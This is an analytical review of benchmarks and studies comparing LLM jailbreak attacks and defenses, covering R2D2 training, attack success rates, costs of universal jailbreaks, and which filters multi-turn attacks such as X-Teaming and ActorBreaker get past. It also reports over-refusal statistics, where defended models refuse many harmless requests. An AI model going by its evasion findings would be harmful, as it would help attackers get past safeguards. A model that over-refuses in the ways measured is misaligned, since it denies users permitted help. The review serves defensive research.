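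HarmBench also excludes tasks that many people might want done for innocent reasons. This makes a successful attack more clearly harmful, but it leaves out the borderline requests that overcautious defenses tend to refuse wrongly, and HarmBench has no matched set of harmless requests to measure those refusals.

Nearly all of the 33 "LLMs and defenses" in HarmBench are models as their developers released them, rather than added defenses. Mazeika and colleagues left out filters and other separate checks because a fair test of a filter needs attacks tailored to it, whereas a standard set of attacks is more informative about a model's own training. However, Anthropic's and Google's services had filters that outsiders couldn't switch off, so the success rates against Claude 2, under 5 percent for every attack, reflect both the model and its filters.

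No entry tests a system prompt as a defense. Mazeika and colleagues list system prompts as a kind of defense, along with refusal training and adversarial training, but every defense they tested is a model, and they never compared a model with a safety prompt to the same model without one.

HarmBench offers evidence that training affects how well a model resists jailbreaks. The GCG attack succeeded on 32.5, 30.0 and 37.5 percent of tasks against the Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, so the largest model was no more resistant than one a tenth its size. Against Vicuna-7B, a differently fine-tuned version of Llama 2, GCG succeeded on 65.5 percent.

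### R2D2 step by step

Mazeika and colleagues built one defense themselves, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains a model on attacks that keep improving against it. Generating these attacks is slow, since GCG needs about 20 minutes on an A100, a data-center processor, to produce a single attack prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of attack prompts and improves them a little in every round instead of starting from scratch each time.

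1. Take a base model, here Mistral 7B, and a pool of 180 attack prompts. Each prompt x has a target t, a string that begins a compliant answer.
2. Draw eight prompts from the pool and run five steps of GCG on each, against the model in its current state.
3. Compute two losses on the updated prompts. The first, L_away = −log(1 − f(t | x)), is high when the model f gives the compliant string a high probability. The second, L_toward = −log f(r | x), is high when the model gives a fixed refusal r a low probability.
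4. Compute an ordinary training loss, L_SFT, on a set of conversations, so that the model goes on learning to be useful.
5. Change the weights to reduce L_away + L_toward + L_SFT, and go back to step 2. Every 50 rounds, reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

The training ran for 500 rounds and took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Building eight new attack prompts from scratch in every round would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

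The table compares the resulting model with Zephyr 7B, which its developers trained for helpfulness from the same base model, and with Llama 2 7B Chat. TAP is another attack that uses a language model to rewrite requests. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published results for the 16 text attacks, one of which is the unmodified request.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
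|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |
| Average of 7 suffix attacks | 63% | 3% | 14% |
| Average of 9 other attacks | 62% | 31% | 4% |

R2D2 gives excellent protection against the kind of attack it was trained on and much less against others. Mazeika and colleagues reach the same conclusion and suggest training on several different attacks. They also report that R2D2 has the third-lowest average attack success rate among the open models, behind two versions of Llama 2. That average overstates its general robustness because seven of the 16 attacks are suffix attacks like GCG, and R2D2 would have ranked worse on a list with more rewriting attacks.

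The protection also weakens when a request comes with background material. Without any jailbreak, the R2D2 model complied with 1 percent of the standard harmful requests and 48 percent of those with background material. Zephyr complied with 83 and 86 percent, respectively.

On MT-Bench, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 7.3 for Zephyr. Mazeika and colleagues treat Mistral 7B Instruct as the natural comparison because Zephyr had an extra stage of preference training that the R2D2 model didn't. But Mistral 7B Instruct was also trained differently, and the paper doesn't include a model trained the same way as R2D2 without the two attack losses. The half-point gap is therefore a rough estimate of how much R2D2 lowers the score. The paper also doesn't report how often the model refuses harmless requests, although overuse of the fixed refusal is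 the most obvious way for such training to go wrong.

### What came after

The 2024 benchmarks are still used, partly as components of newer tools. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which turns published attacks into runnable code, can load JailbreakBench's goals alongside other collections and lets researchers swap the judge. This makes it easier to rerun many attacks under one set of conditions, provided researchers choose the same ones.

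MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, took up a different problem: how much of a model's unsafe behavior comes from the jailbreak. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, send each harmful request to a model twice over, first in plain words and then in jailbroken form. They judge both answers by a standard that MLCommons also uses in a separate safety benchmark. The main measure is

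Resilience Gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack.

The benchmark has 264 plain requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. Across eight open-weight models and 11 attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08 to 18.65 percent. The average gap for the three smaller models was about 21 points. Requests about violent crime showed the largest change, from 1.56 percent unsafe (only three of 192 answers) to 16.67 percent.

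Pairing the requests in this way prevents the common mistake of crediting a jailbreak with answers the model would have given anyway. JailbreakBench's 90 percent success rate for the role-play template on Vicuna, for example, doesn't show how many of those goals Vicuna would have helped with if asked plainly. But the gap between the plain and disguised rates is zero both for a model that helps with every harmful request and for one that refuses everything, so readers need the two rates as well.

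Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to interpret the disguised requests, the judge may have failed to interpret the answers, or the models may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The last would help them resist jailbreaks, but they could then also refuse harmless questions in unusual formats.

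The benchmark doesn't measure utility, so it can't detect whether this happens. Maple and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading its scores alongside capability scores. They may later test separately whether a model refuses because of the jailbreak's form or because of the harmful request inside it.

The judge's error rates on a human-labeled sample also don't fit the benchmark's results. On that sample, the judge missed 16.4 percent of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9 percent of the safe ones. At those rates, it would flag 37.9 percent of the benchmark's answers as unsafe even if all of them were safe, but the reported rates are 11 and 19 percent. The labeled sample must therefore have been harder to judge than the benchmark's answers, perhaps because it had fewer plain refusals, and the judge's accuracy on the benchmark is unknown. Maple and colleagues warn against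 taking the unsafe rates as precise, and the same caution applies to the gap of 7.57 points.

Unlike JailbreakBench, MLCommons keeps its attack prompts private so that developers can't train on them. This makes a good score less likely to come from memorizing the test, but it also means outsiders can't rerun it.

The research organization FAR.AI tested four commercial systems in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), using requests about mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and another 500 with expert guidance. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of five areas.

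The random combinations included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. Expert guidance raised the counts to 385 and 231 with half as many attempts. Neither method found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to a target through repeated queries, so a count of zero means only that a system withstood fixed prompts.

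A price in dollars is easier to interpret than an attack success rate, and the differences between companies are too large to be due to chance. But the test scores each product as a whole, so an outsider can't separate the effects of safety training, filters and any hidden system prompt. Timm and colleagues sensibly recommend independent filters on inputs and outputs, among other measures, but a ranking of whole products can't show how much each filter contributes.

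### Where this leaves safety prompts

These leaderboards give developers almost no information about whether to add a safety reminder. None of JailbreakBench's five original defenses is prompt-based, and neither HarmBench nor the MLCommons benchmark compares a model with and without added safety text. This lack of results is not evidence that such defenses are weak.

There is also no technical obstacle to testing a reminder on JailbreakBench, which accepts any code that wraps around a model. A reminder is about the simplest wrapper possible. Chao and colleagues list the Defensive Prompt Patch paper among the early users of the benchmark's goals. However, that paper was promoting its own method, and shared leaderboards were supposed to improve on self-reported results. Maple and colleagues mention another benchmark from 2024, JailTrickBench, that did vary system prompts, as one of several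 influences on how well attacks work.

The leaderboards do support one modest conclusion, that safety training and a safety prompt together were not enough to protect Llama-2. The model had both in JailbreakBench, and the random-search attack still succeeded on 90 percent of the goals. Measuring how much the prompt added, against this attack or the weaker ones, would have required one more run without it.

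A researcher could adapt the MLCommons design for such a test with few changes. They would run the same model with and without the reminder on three sets of requests: plain harmful requests, the same requests in jailbroken form, and harmless requests with the same jailbreaks applied. The third set would show whether the reminder had made the model better at recognizing harm or just more likely to refuse unusual prompts.

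## Studies that test prompts, filters and fine-tuning side by side

The 2024 leaderboards hardly tested safety reminders, but three later studies tested them alongside filters and fine-tuned models. *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too* (Mai, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced USEBench, a benchmark that measures how much usefulness honest users lose when a defense is added. Xu and colleagues followed their survey with an experiment, called Security Cube, on five defenses. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 defenses on a single model. A fourth study, *PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covered 49 models but no fine-tuning defense.

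Comparisons of this kind are recent. In *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024), Zihao Xu and others tested nine attacks against seven defenses. They believed it was the first systematic evaluation of its kind. Later researchers disagree about whether the study measured usefulness. Mai and colleagues write that it didn't, but Security Cube lists it among only five of 28 earlier works that did. That list is unreliable, because it omits PandaGuard, which measured answer quality.

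| Study | Attacks | Models | Prompt-based defenses | Filters | Fine-tuning | Test of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USEBench | 6 | 7 | Self-Reminder, ICD, PAT | Perplexity filter | SafeUnlearn, CST | Exam accuracy, over-refusal |
| Security Cube | 13 | 2 | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard, Hidden State Guard, Aligner | Circuit breakers | Task accuracy |
| TeleAI-Safety | 19 | 1 | Self-Reminder, ICD, goal prioritization, RPO | Perplexity filter, Prompt Guard, GuardReasoner, self-evaluation | Five methods | None |
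| PandaGuard | 19 | 49 | Self-Reminder, ICD, goal prioritization, RPO | Perplexity filter, self-evaluation | None | AlpacaEval |

The table leaves out methods from other families, such as SmoothLLM. For PandaGuard, it lists defenses that Shen and colleagues implemented. They implemented 12 and ran nine of them in the benchmark.

### How USEBench scores a defense

USEBench has a separate set of prompts for each of the three things it measures.

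- Utility: 570 multiple-choice questions, ten from each subject in MMLU. The prompt tells the model to consider every option and to answer in a set format, and an answer in any other format counts as wrong.
- Safety: about 3,000 jailbreak prompts, which Mai and colleagues made by applying six attacks to harmful requests from AdvBench.
- Exaggerated safety: 500 requests that sound harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito". Half of them carry the label "harmless" and half "controversial", so some of the refusals that count as mistakes are open to debate.

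A judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, labels each reply to the last two sets as compliance, refusal, or mixed, meaning that it refuses but then helps anyway. A mixed reply counts as a successful attack if the request was harmful and as a refusal if it was harmless, so it counts against the defense either way. The judge labels any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even an inaccurate one, so some of the successful attacks may have produced nothing an attacker could use.

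Mai and colleagues combine the three results in one score, the USEIndex:

USEIndex = ∛(accuracy × (1 − ASR) × (1 − over-refusal rate)).

Because the formula multiplies the terms, a model that refuses everything scores zero, and so does one that every attack succeeds against. An ordinary average would still give such models credit for their other results. Like other composite scores, the formula also fixes how much over-refusal a given gain in safety can justify. On average across the seven models, Self-Reminder raised the over-refusal rate from 15 to 40 percent and did not change accuracy. To keep the USEIndex from falling, it would have had to cut the attack success rate from 41 to about 16 percent. It cut the rate only to 25 percent, so by this measure the models did slightly better with no defense.

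### What the defenses gained and cost

The seven models were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Vicuna-7B, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The three prompt-based defenses were Self-Reminder, ICD and Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT). Like RPO, PAT appends safety text found by automated search.

Mai and colleagues tested two fine-tuning defenses. SafeUnlearn trains a model to forget harmful knowledge, and Configurable Safety Tuning (CST) trains it on synthetic examples of preferred and rejected answers. The team downloaded models the defenses' developers had already trained, so they could test SafeUnlearn only on Vicuna and the older Mistral, and CST only on Llama-3.

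The USEIndex scores below are the published ones. The other figures are averages of the published results for each model.

| Defense | Models tested | Accuracy | ASR | Over-refusal | USEIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 51% | 41% | 15% | 0.63 |
| Perplexity filter | 7 | 51% | 41% | 15% | 0.63 |
| SmoothLLM | 7 | 51% | 33% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Self-Reminder | 7 | 51% | 25% | 40% | 0.61 |
| ICD | 7 | 46% | 28% | 38% | 0.59 |
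| PAT | 7 | 44% | 34% | 30% | 0.59 |
| SafeUnlearn | 2 | 50% | 7% | 41% | 0.65 |
| CST | 1 | 62% | 3% | 95% | 0.31 |

Mai and colleagues conclude that no mainstream defense preserves both safety and performance. The table supports this, since every defense that reduced successful attacks also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Among the defenses tested on all seven models, SmoothLLM had fewer successful attacks, fewer refusals and better accuracy than PAT, though it added an average delay of 0.83 seconds. No other defense in that group beat one that had any effect on all three measures.

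The averages don't show how much the results differed between models. Self-Reminder worked well on the GPT models. On GPT-4, it cut the average attack success rate from 34 to 11 percent and improved exam accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, though over-refusal rose from 9 to 22 percent. GPT-4 reasoned at greater length with a prompt-based defense, which may explain the higher accuracy. On the newer Mistral model, the reminder only cut attack success from 72 to 62 percent. Llama-3 resisted 98 percent of the attacks without a defense, so the reminder could hardly make it safer, but over-refusal still rose from 19 to 76 percent.

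Some of the lost usefulness had little to do with caution. Llama-2 with ICD refused 91 percent of the harmless requests. Mai and colleagues read the replies and found that the model was refusing the harmful example in the ICD prompt and never addressing the user's question. PAT reduced Llama-2's exam accuracy from 31 to 2 percent, even though its developers had prepared PAT's text specifically for Llama-2.

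The wording of the reminder may also have raised the refusal figures. Mai and colleagues describe Self-Reminder as putting safety ahead of usability, and they illustrate it with an instruction that safety is more important than helpfulness. This wording is closer to goal prioritization than to the original reminder to be a responsible ChatGPT.

USEBench offers almost no evidence about filters. It tested only one, a perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000, and the filter's results match those of the undefended models in every published figure. At that threshold, it seems to have blocked almost nothing, harmful or harmless. Results from Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that a stricter threshold can block too much.

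Mai and colleagues left out output filters because a model has already been jailbroken once it writes something harmful. But the attacker gets nothing if a filter withholds the answer. An operator who wants to know what users can extract from a system also needs results for guard models, which are one of the main alternatives to a reminder.

### Does fine-tuning really come first?

Mai and colleagues write in their abstract that fine-tuning performs best overall, though unevenly across models. SafeUnlearn has the highest USEIndex of all the defenses, but CST, the other fine-tuning method, has the lowest by a wide margin. Their average is 0.48, well below the score of every prompt-based defense. The scores in the table also come from different sets of models, so they aren't directly comparable.

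Calculating the index separately for the three models that had a fine-tuned version gives a fairer comparison. The figures below come from applying Mai and colleagues' formula to their published results.

| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Self-Reminder | ICD | PAT | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.64 (SafeUnlearn) |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.66 (SafeUnlearn) |
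| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.31 (CST) |

SafeUnlearn does better in this comparison than in the published ranking, where it led SmoothLLM by only 0.01. Part of its lead on Mistral comes from a side effect of the extra training, which fixed the undefended model's frequent failure to use the required answer format and so raised exam accuracy from 18 to 50 percent. But SafeUnlearn would still have come first on Mistral, with a score of 0.45, if accuracy had stayed at 18 percent.

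The Vicuna results are the study's best evidence for fine-tuning, because accuracy on that model was almost the same with every defense. SafeUnlearn, a fine-tuning method, and Self-Reminder, a prompt, led to similar over-refusal rates (40 and 38 percent), but attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time with SafeUnlearn and 36 percent with Self-Reminder.

CST's poor result is harder to interpret. Llama-3 was already so resistant to these attacks that every active defense lowered its score, and CST lowered it the most. This test doesn't show how CST would have done on Vicuna, or whether SafeUnlearn would have sharply lowered Llama-3's score. Fine-tuning may appear uneven across models only because one method is much better than the other.

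SafeUnlearn's low attack success rates were also measured on a fixed set of prompts. Four of the six attacks use ready-made wording and the other two use prompts optimized in advance, so an attacker who worked directly against the fine-tuned model might do better. The model also refuses two-fifths of harmless requests that sound alarming, which would frustrate many users even if it is the best on the list.

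### Security Cube

Xu and colleagues ran a harder test of fewer defenses. They used 200 harmful goals from HarmBench and 13 attacks, including some that took several turns of conversation. Trial-and-error attacks could use the defended system's replies to refine later attempts. Two judge models scored the answers, and human reviewers settled disagreements between them. The team tested the defenses on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

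Besides Self-Reminder, Llama Guard and circuit breakers, the study includes two less familiar defenses. Hidden State Guard runs the request through a language model and uses a classifier on the model's internal states to decide whether to block the request. Aligner uses a second model to rewrite the target model's answer, so it belongs with the output filters even though it doesn't only block answers.

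The reductions in the table are relative to the undefended model and average the published results for the 13 attacks.

| Defense | ASR reduction, Mistral | ASR reduction, Llama-3 | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay | Accuracy on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 31% | 91% | 87 | None | 1.4 s | Little or no loss |
| Llama Guard | 69% | 58% | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s | Little or no loss |
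| Hidden State Guard | 88% | 92% | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s | Little or no loss |
| Aligner | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s | Loss from rewriting |
| Circuit breakers | 71% | 77% | None | None | 0.2 s | Small loss |

Adding a sentence or two of safety text to the prompt ranks last among the defenses on Mistral but almost first on Llama-3, where it beats both circuit breakers and Llama Guard. Xu and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's weaker safety training, and Xie and colleagues gave the same explanation when their reminder did little for Vicuna. USEBench closely matches the Mistral result, even with different goals and mostly different attacks. Self-Reminder cut attack success on the same version of Mistral by 30 percent.

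The gap between the two models is even wider in absolute terms. If the reductions apply to the undefended rates that Xu and colleagues list, attacks would still succeed about 40 percent of the time on Mistral and about 5 percent on Llama-3 with the reminder. With circuit breakers, they would succeed about 17 percent of the time on Mistral and about 12 percent on Llama-3. Fine-tuning is the safer choice for a model whose earlier safety training is weak or unknown because its results vary less between models.

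The results also vary widely by attack. On Mistral, the reminder had no effect on two of the 13 attacks but stopped 78 percent of otherwise successful attempts with a multilingual attack. Llama Guard stopped no otherwise successful attempts with two automated rewriting attacks on Llama-3. Hidden State Guard stopped at least 96 percent of such attempts for 11 attacks on both models. It did much worse against the multilingual attack and ActorBreaker, an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation.

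ActorBreaker reversed the usual ranking of defenses on Llama-3. The reminder cut the attack's success by 62 percent, compared with 52 for Llama Guard, 46 for Hidden State Guard and 24 for circuit breakers. One possible reason is that safety text in the system prompt stays in the model's context throughout a conversation, while a filter may check only harmless-looking pieces of it. On Mistral the reminder cut the attack's success by just 15 percent, so it isn't a reliable defense against conversational attacks in general.

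Small differences in these averages are unreliable. Xu and colleagues report two different rates for some attacks on the same undefended Mistral with the same set of goals. One attack's rate is 23 percent in the main results and 46 percent in the appendix. Each reduction is calculated as a share of the undefended rate, so an error in that rate changes how strong the defense appears.

### The missing refusal test

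Xu and colleagues measured usefulness with tasks such as arithmetic, logic, calculus and questions about American football. They conclude that a safety prompt doesn't harm the model's performance on harmless questions. That conclusion goes well beyond what they tested, because few people would expect a safety prompt to make a model refuse a calculus problem.

USEBench tested the same reminder defense on the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Exam accuracy fell by only two points, which fits the Security Cube result, but the refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 19 to 76 percent. Reminders reduce usefulness most on requests of this kind, which only USEBench included.

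Xu and colleagues recommend filters that act before the model answers, mainly because of the results for Hidden State Guard, the best-performing defense. The study did not test whether this filter also blocks harmless requests that sound dangerous. Llama Guard, the other filter that acts on requests, was less effective than circuit breakers on both models.

The case for circuit breakers has the same weakness. Xu and colleagues report a small loss of accuracy and credit the training method with preserving most of the model's abilities. They didn't check how often the trained model refuses borderline requests, the measure on which SafeUnlearn and CST did worst in USEBench. Circuit breakers work differently, so they may not have the same problem, but this comparison doesn't rule it out.

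### Larger grids

In TeleAI-Safety, Chen and colleagues tested 29 defenses, with many from each family, on Vicuna-7B. They used 342 harmful requests and 19 attacks, which succeeded 51 percent of the time on average without a defense. The table gives the lowest and highest average attack success rates in each family, calculated from their results.

| Family | Defenses | Lowest average ASR | Highest average ASR |
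|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | 4 | 15% (ICD) | 26% (RPO) |
| Filter | 4 | 16% (GuardReasoner) | 27% (perplexity filter) |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 16% (Backdoor Alignment) | 38% (Layer-AdvPatcher) |

The results for the families of defenses overlap almost completely, and the difference between the best and worst fine-tuning methods is larger than any difference between the families. Self-Reminder, at 23 percent, and goal prioritization, at 24 percent, rank in the middle of the 29 defenses. The best was RA-LLM, at 13 percent, which removes parts of the request and checks what remains. One attack that only rewords the request still succeeded at least 35 percent of the time against every defense, compared with 54 percent against the undefended model.

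Chen and colleagues discuss trade-offs between safety and utility, but their comparison of defenses reports only attack success, so ICD's second place overall doesn't account for any loss of usefulness. In USEBench, ICD raised Vicuna's over-refusal rate from 11 to 26 percent. It also improved Vicuna's safety far less than in Chen and colleagues' comparison, reducing the average attack success rate from 56 to 47 percent.

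Changing the judge could also shift the results by more than most of the differences in the table. Chen and colleagues used 19 evaluation methods to score attacks on the undefended Vicuna. For the rewriting attack PAIR, success rates ranged from 2 to 98 percent depending on the method. Compared with that range, a gap of two or three points between a reminder and a filter means very little.

PandaGuard covers the widest range of models of these studies, and it does measure usefulness. Shen and colleagues used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful goals and counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the maximum harmfulness score. They used Llama-3.1-8B for every attack that needed a model to help write its prompts. This keeps the attacks comparable across targets but makes the attacker much less able to adapt to each one.

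The attacks were fairly weak as a result. The strongest succeeded 24 percent of the time on average, and attacks on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 succeeded less than 3 percent of the time without added defenses. Defenses typically lowered a model's overall attack success rate by a third to a half. Small open models improved the most, since the large commercial ones had little room to improve.

The two most protective methods in PandaGuard were paraphrasing, which rewords the request, and Semantic SmoothLLM, which makes several reworded copies of it. Methods of the SmoothLLM type used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model. Some defenses reduced answer quality on AlpacaEval by up to 25 percent. Self-evaluation gave strong protection with a marked loss of quality, while the perplexity filter gave weak protection with little loss of quality.

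In PandaGuard, all the defenses reduced attack success, including the prompt-based ones, but Shen and colleagues don't single out any reminder or set of examples as one of the best. They suggest paraphrasing as a practical compromise. In TeleAI-Safety, paraphrasing was among the weaker defenses, with an average attack success rate of 27 percent, and Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of limited effectiveness. None of the strongest commercial models in PandaGuard was comparable to Vicuna, so the studies may disagree partly because they tested different models.

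PandaGuard includes no fine-tuning defenses, so it can't settle how prompts compare with training. It compares models trained differently by their developers, and newer models were not consistently safer than older ones. Qwen3, for example, could be easier to jailbreak than Qwen2.5. Shen and colleagues infer that safety depends on deliberate training rather than on a model's size or age. That fits the HarmBench results, but we can learn little from it about how much an operator could gain by training a finished model further.

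### What the fine-tuning results rest on

"Fine-tuning" in these studies covers very different kinds of training. Besides SafeUnlearn, CST and circuit breakers, it includes the five methods in TeleAI-Safety:

- Backdoor Alignment plants a hidden trigger during training that can later switch on safe behavior. Its developers designed it to protect models against harmful fine-tuning, a different threat from jailbreak prompts.
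- C-advipo trains the model against attacks on its internal representation of the text, which avoids having to search for actual attack prompts. It reduced average attack success to 25 percent.
- Safety-Tuned LLaMAs mixes safety examples into ordinary instruction training, and it also reached 25 percent.
- DELMAN and Layer-AdvPatcher edit selected parameters or layers. They were the two weakest of the five, at 31 and 38 percent.

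Results in this group varied so widely that an average would be almost useless to a developer. Backdoor Alignment did about as well as the best guard model, while Layer-AdvPatcher ranked below all 28 other defenses. R2D2's results also varied by type of attack.

Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, to find out whether newer models resist HarmBench attacks because their developers had trained on HarmBench, rather than to test a defense. Training on the benchmark cut the average attack success rate by 28 points on HarmBench's goals and by 26 points on a new set of goals. If that result is correct, the protection carried over almost fully to requests the models hadn't seen.

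However, all 13 figures for the fine-tuned Qwen on the new goals are identical to those for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench, which is almost certainly a copying error. In the unaffected results, fine-tuning still reduced attack success from 56 to 36 percent for Qwen on HarmBench, and from 55 to 37 percent for Mistral on the new goals. Neither model has reliable figures for both sets of goals, so we can't tell how much protection either lost when the goals changed. Xu and colleagues also didn't report whether the training made the models refuse more harmless requests.

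All the models in these fine-tuning tests have seven or eight billion parameters and date from 2023 or 2024. Many started with weak safety training, which left a lot of room for improvement. The one clear test on a model that already resisted the attacks was CST on Llama-3, and CST made that model nearly useless for borderline questions. None of the studies shows what a developer would gain by applying these methods to a current frontier model, which has already been through extensive safety training.

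### Who pays for the training

Circuit breakers appear to add almost no overhead in the Security Cube results because Xu and colleagues measured overhead only after training. They write elsewhere in their survey that training takes computing time, expertise and high-quality data, all of which a developer needs again for each model. Training with R2D2, for example, took 128 GPU-hours. Mai and colleagues did not have to do this training themselves because they downloaded models that the developers of SafeUnlearn and CST had already trained.

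Relying on finished models limits which versions a defense can cover. Mai and colleagues had a SafeUnlearn version of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 but none of v0.3, which was slightly easier to attack. An operator who upgraded to v0.3 would have had to drop the defense or train the new version. The same reminder can be used with both versions without preparation, although it protected neither of them well.

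Security Cube reports that a reminder adds 87 tokens to each request, so a service with a million requests a day would process 87 million more tokens daily. Circuit breakers add no tokens but require training the model. For a developer whose model serves many people, a single round of training can cost less than the extra tokens. A small company with a few thousand requests a day would spend very little on the tokens, and the staff needed to train and test a model could cost far more than they save.

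Fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights. Mai and colleagues had no fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and a business that rents such a model usually can't apply circuit breakers or SafeUnlearn to it. The provider decides how much safety training the model gets and how readily it refuses. The customer can add a reminder, which was fairly effective on both GPT models in USEBench but led to more refusals, or filter the model's inputs or outputs.

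## Filters compared with one another, in the laboratory and in use

The side-by-side studies tested few of the available filters, so they give little help to a customer who wants to choose one. Wang and colleagues tested 13 filter configurations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured safety, false positives, delay and memory use. Six of the configurations come from three guard models, Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which they tried once on requests and once on answers. They also included Prompt Guard, the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM, which they count as a filter. The remaining four configurations come from three other methods:

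- SelfDefend has a second language model check the request while the target model works on its answer. In the "direct" version, the second model looks for a harmful part of the request. In the "intent" version, it first summarizes what the user wants.
- GradSafe pairs the request with a compliant answer and computes the gradients, the signals that training would use to adjust the target model's weights. Harmful requests tend to produce similar gradients in certain weights.
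- Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the target model's tendency to refuse changes when the request changes slightly. Like GradSafe, it needs access to the inside of the target model.

### Thirteen configurations against nine attacks

The table gives average attack success rates over nine attacks, on Llama-3 and on Vicuna-13B. GPT-4o scored the answers for harmfulness, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer got the highest of five possible scores. The "leaderboard" column gives each filter's place in the published ranking. The last column is our own recalculation, explained below.

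| Filter | ASR, Llama-3 | ASR, Vicuna | Leaderboard | ASR and false positives only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner, input | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 | 4 |
| GuardReasoner, output | 14.1% | 19.2% | 11 | 1 |
| WildGuard, input | 14.3% | 18.5% | 6 | 7 (tie) |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 41.1% | 5 | 6 |
| SelfDefend, intent | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 | 5 |
| WildGuard, output | 15.8% | 22.5% | 4 | 2 |
| SelfDefend, direct | 16.0% | 24.0% | 8 | 12 |
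| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 | 3 |
| GradSafe | 22.4% | 63.9% | 10 | 10 |
| Llama Guard, output | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 | 7 (tie) |
| Llama Guard, input | 22.7% | 50.6% | 7 | 11 |
| No filter | 23.7% | 62.3% | – | – |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 57.0% | 9 | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 | 13 |

(The unfiltered Vicuna figure is the mean of the nine published rates, which doesn't match the 64.9 percent printed in the paper.)

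Even the best filter seems to remove less than half of the successful attacks on Llama-3. Much of what remains comes from X-Teaming, in which several language models plan a conversation and revise it as it unfolds. X-Teaming succeeded on 91 percent of goals without a filter and on more than 90 percent with 11 of the 13 configurations. With Gradient Cuff, its success rate was 64 percent on Llama-3 but 93 percent on Vicuna. On the other eight attacks, GuardReasoner on inputs cut the average success rate from 15 percent to under 4. Operators can therefore expect this use of GuardReasoner to help far more than the overall average suggests if users paste in known jailbreaks, but to do almost nothing against patient, automated attackers.

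SmoothLLM's result looks like a measurement problem. With SmoothLLM, the success rate of ActorAttack, another conversational attack, rose from 23 to 89 percent. Without that attack, SmoothLLM's average attack success rate would be slightly below the unfiltered model's instead of above it. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to random character changes helping mainly against suffix attacks. That would explain a lack of benefit, but not a fourfold increase, which also appears on Vicuna.

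The Vicuna results show which filters work on their own and which depend on the target model. GradSafe let through 64 percent of attack prompts on Llama-3 and more than 99 percent on Vicuna, probably because it relies on signals from the target's safety training, which is weaker in Vicuna. GuardReasoner, applied to inputs, let through 28 percent on Llama-3 and 27 percent on Vicuna. Prompt Guard trailed GuardReasoner by 3 points on Llama-3 but by 19 on Vicuna, because Llama-3 refuses many of the attacks that Prompt Guard misses.

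### Taking the leaderboard apart

Several of the safer filters also flagged many harmless requests. SelfDefend's direct version flagged 22.1 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, the highest rate in the study. Gradient Cuff flagged 8.3 percent of the AlpacaEval instructions, which is arguably worse because those are ordinary requests that hardly resemble attacks.

To rank the filters, Wang and colleagues scored each one on ASR, pass guardrail rate, delay, memory and false positives, rescaled each measure so that the best filter got 1 and the worst got 0, and averaged the results. Delay and memory together make up 40 percent of the score, and false positives only 20. Prompt Guard ranks first even though it lets about 60 percent of the attack prompts through. It is so small that it scores close to 1 on delay and memory, and Llama-3 itself refuses enough of the attack prompts to keep the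 ASR reasonably low.

In our own average of only the published scores for ASR and false positives, GuardReasoner on outputs moves from eleventh place to first, and Prompt Guard drops to third. GuardReasoner and WildGuard on outputs both dominate Prompt Guard on these two measures. SmoothLLM's doubtful ASR sets the bottom of the safety scale, but GuardReasoner on outputs still comes first without SmoothLLM.

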